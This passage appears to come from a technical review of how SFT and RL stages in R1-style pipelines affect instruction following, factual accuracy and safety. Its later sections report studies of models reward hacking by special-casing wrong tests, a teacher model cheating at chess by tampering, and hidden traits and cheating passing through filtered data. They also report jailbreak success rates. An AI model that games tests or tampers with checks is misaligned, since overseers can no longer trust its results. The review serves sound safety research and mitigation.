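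The subject matter can't fully explain the drop either, since ZTE's model scored much higher on IFEval after SFT on ordinary mathematics answers. Huan and colleagues report a single SFT learning rate, 5×10⁻⁵, and gentler settings might have made the drop smaller, as they did for Joshi and colleagues. A wider range of subjects didn't help. After SFT on filtered answers to 232,000 questions that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, the same base model scored 31.7% on IFEval, while an RL model trained on that collection scored 72.0%.

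In one example of the damage, the researchers asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model did so. The SFT model began with "Okay, so I need to", deliberated about the order of the steps for more than 3,000 tokens, and stopped mid-sentence without writing the email. The mathematics solutions it had learned from were all correct, but none had required it to stop deliberating and follow such an instruction.

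### Factual accuracy

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several reasoning models with related models on two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. DeepSeek fine-tuned the models in the first four rows on R1's 800,000 samples.

| Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B → distilled model | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
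| Qwen2.5-32B → distilled model | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → distilled model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → distilled model | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |

All four distilled models got worse on average, while R1 did better than V3. A likely reason is that the distilled models had no RL after SFT, and R1's SimpleQA score recovered during that RL stage.

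RL doesn't reliably improve factual accuracy. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues found that models trained by SFT alone or RL alone tended to repeat the same mistaken idea in different words. RL-only models also sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. In both groups, the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

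Researchers disagree about whether SFT followed by RL prevents the problem. All four models trained this way in the study by Yao and colleagues improved, but a January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also cites work in which RL increased factual errors even after SFT. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) suggests that the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer. It classified 200 errors by cause and traced most to incorrect reasoning steps. Like such a reward, a filter that checks only final answers accepts a correct result reached through an invented fact.

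These comparisons can't settle the question. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review from October, points out that the paired models differ in data, rewards and optimisation method all at once. R1 was also trained from the same base model as V3, not from V3 itself.

### Refusing harmful requests

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 on 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination, harm to people and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

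| Questions | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Illegal activity | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Harm to people | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| All, with jailbreak prompts | 36.4 | 85.9 |
| All, with DeepSeek's external filter | 5.3 | 8.5 |

R1 was clearly less safe than V3, especially against jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe. DeepSeek's online service adds an external filter, which looks for keywords and passes suspicious conversations to V3 for review. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without that filter.

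Much of the unsafe material is in the reasoning rather than the final answer. Without the external filter, V3 scored 67.0% and R1 scored 35.0% on HarmBench, a public test where higher scores mean safer responses. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, its score rose to 58.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's low score mainly to its reproducing copyrighted material such as song lyrics. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the reasoning raised greater safety concerns than the final answers.

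R1 had these weaknesses even though its final RL stage rewarded harmlessness. DeepSeek's safety tables include V3 and the finished R1 but not Dev2 or Dev3, so they don't show whether the rejection-sampling stage made the model less safe or whether R1 simply had less safety training than V3.

Results for the distilled models are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six with chat models from the same families. In one test, the models had to recognise risky content in multiple-choice questions. In another, the researchers counted harmful answers to risky requests.

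| Distilled model | Risk recognition: chat model → distilled | Harmful answers: chat model → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the decline in risk recognition, which affected four of the six models. All six also got worse at recognising discrimination, by 2 to 25 points. But the average rate of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, because the models that had given the most harmful answers improved.

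The comparison also overstates what some models lost. Yao and colleagues report that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen versions were trained from base models, and Huan and colleagues report the same for the 7-billion-parameter version. If so, these models never had the chat versions' safety training and couldn't have lost it. Llama 3.3 70B is a fairer case, since Meta released it only as a chat model. Its distilled version was worse at recognising risks but gave half as many harmful answers.

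### Results from 2026

More recent comparisons suggest that reasoning models can be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a January 2026 study from Huawei, ranked 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters by safety. The top three were all reasoning models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and a thinking version of Qwen3-Next. The study also warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, which makes the training method a more likely cause of unsafe behavior than reasoning itself.

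Jupiter-N and Microsoft AI's model, both from 2026, also kept the general behaviour that their developers tested. Neither developer reported a full-scale run without general data, so it is unclear how much this data helped.

### The safety tax and ways to reduce it

A developer can restore refusals with further training, but this may weaken the model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied the two steps in sequence. Reasoning training improved reasoning and reduced safety, and the safety training that followed did the reverse. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance J caused by safety training:

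Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ the model after it. A negative Δ means the developer has paid the tax.

One remedy is to mix safety data with ordinary reasoning data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its distilled models on about 50,000 samples of both kinds. Average risk recognition rose by 10.7 points and refusals by 18.4, with no notable loss in mathematics, science or code. The reasoning samples act as replay, though the team didn't report a run without them.

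The format of the safety examples also matters. *SafeChain* (2025) introduces a set of safety examples with full reasoning and reports that this set outperformed existing safety datasets on R1's two smallest distilled models while preserving their reasoning ability. Long traces may not be necessary, since other researchers found a better balance between safety and reasoning with shorter ones, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). That paper also cites a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

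RL is another option. *SAVeR²* first trains the model on examples to consider safety in its reasoning, then applies RL on moderately difficult prompts, with several rewards that a program can check. For an R1-style pipeline, the simplest step is to include safety examples in the SFT mixture from the start instead of repairing the model afterwards.

### Subliminal learning

Developers can at least look for unsafe answers in their data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass through data that contain no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical version of the experiment:

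1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by telling it in a hidden instruction that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any output with words or the wrong format.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, learns to reproduce the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

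The student names owls far more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the outputs and that each student learned from 10,000 of the rest. It reports that traits also passed through code and reasoning traces.

In these experiments, the trait transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A short calculation shows why a common start helps. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait be a small change δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

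ηJᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher along δ, and usually brings it closer, whether x is a list of numbers or a question about owls. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference in outputs comes from the two starting models, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation applies only to small changes, and a shift in the weights need not be large enough to affect behaviour.

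*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the trait's transfer to rare "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer as the student learning a vector that has much the same effect as the teacher's hidden instruction when added to a model's internal activations.

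### Skills and cheating in unrelated data

The transferred trait can be more complex than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted letters with 59.8% accuracy. In a version with weaker transfer, the student reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%.

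This result matters for general capability because the channel carried a useful skill. If the same thing happens in an R1-style pipeline, the reasoning samples may pass on abilities that the checkpoint gained from RL, even when those abilities never appear in the text. The general data might then not account for every improvement outside mathematics and code.

In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by tampering. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. A third teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

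The chess and French results depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. These contain more information than the sampled text, which is all that rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses. In a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained only on sampled text learned the format but nothing useful about the function. The letter-counting student was also trained only on text, so that experiment is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than the chess and French ones.

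Vo and colleagues tested repeated restarts. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, kept only the number lists it wrote that contained nothing but digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then produced the training data for the next fresh copy, for ten generations. The trait weakened but did not disappear, with the share of answers naming owls falling from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three teachers for having many outputs that passed the filter.

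A behavioural test can miss part of the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction.

### Whether this applies to R1

R1's training meets the main condition for subliminal learning because Dev2 and V3, which generated much of its training data, descend from the same base model as R1. R1's distilled models started from Qwen and Llama models, so they should be less susceptible.

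It is uncertain whether the effect occurs in training at that scale. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Vo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it results from training only a small adapter, and reports that the transfer vanished when training updated all the weights. A second team also found the effect reliably only with small adapters, but took this as a clue to the mechanism. The original experiments with GPT-4.1 used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. A developer that updates every weight on hundreds of thousands of varied samples may therefore see little or no transfer.

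Using a teacher model unrelated to the student may not completely prevent traits from passing between them. Vo and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between model families.

A model can also pick up another model's hidden preference through RL. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with such a preference scored a student's answers during GRPO, and the student acquired the preference from the scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. DeepSeek used V3, which is related to the model being trained, to judge some of R1's reasoning samples, but a judge has less influence when it accepts or rejects answers for SFT than when it scores them throughout RL.

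Stricter filtering has limits when nobody knows what to look for. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) resampled two teachers' number lists so that their average first digit was the same, and generated other lists with 4 or 14 features banned for both teachers. It concludes that traits pass through whatever channel remains open. These studies all planted a known trait and then measured it, whereas a developer with a new RL checkpoint doesn't have a list of the habits it has picked up.

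### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A check for correct answers can also miss a habit that is visible in the reasoning behind them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant adding a special case for the wrong one. It cheated 28% of the time when given an instruction that encouraged this.

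The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model checked the answers first, then the researchers inspected them by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. This left 146 samples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these samples both with and without the prompt's instruction that encouraged cheating.

The model cheated less after training if the instruction stayed in the prompt, but more than before if the researchers removed it, even though every answer it had learned from was honest. The increase came from the reasoning in the samples, half of which mentioned the test cases and 32% of which stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction in the prompt, the model learned to think about passing tests unprompted.

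The cheating rate is roughly the share of answers in which the model considers cheating, multiplied by the chance that it then cheats. Fine-tuning on honest samples that contain a lot of talk about tests makes the model consider cheating more often but go through with it less often. If the share rises from 10% to 50% and the chance falls from 40% to 20%, the cheating rate rises from 4% to 10%. If the model already considers cheating in most answers, the share has little room to rise, so the cheating rate should fall.

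A reader of the post also suggested this account, and results from other models fit it. Training on the same samples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning can't be the whole cause, because the effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the samples.

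The experiment is small and artificial, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat. But developers often generate answers with a special prompt and then train on them without it, so that the model keeps the prompt's benefits. Restarting from a base model could create a similar mismatch even if the prompt stays the same. If RL has taught the checkpoint to think about how its work will be graded, its correct answers will contain such thoughts more often than the base model's would.

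Keeping actual cheating out of the fine-tuning data is also important. Wang (2026) used a puzzle environment in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the tests. Models learned to cheat during SFT even when only a small fraction of the examples contained cheating. A program that only checks whether the tests pass will accept the tampering, and this kind of verifier error becomes more common on hard problems.

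### Filtering and rewriting the reasoning

Developers can screen the reasoning as well as the result. DeepSeek filtered out mixed languages and long paragraphs to improve readability, and Microsoft AI removed answers that exploited flaws in the reward. A developer could also use a second model to discard traces that discuss tests or graders. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in other models. Such a filter would also remove legitimate debugging, since programmers often have good reason to think about tests.

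Training only on the final answers would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Several readers proposed this test, and the authors agreed it would be informative. It is not a practical remedy for an R1-style pipeline, because the reasoning is what the new model mainly has to learn.

Recontextualization, a later method from Azarbal and others, deliberately changes the prompt between sampling and training. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the developer then trains it on those answers under a more permissive prompt. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt leaves room for cheating. Azarbal and others designed the method for RL, but a developer could apply the same idea to rejection sampling by choosing the sampling prompt as carefully as the filter.
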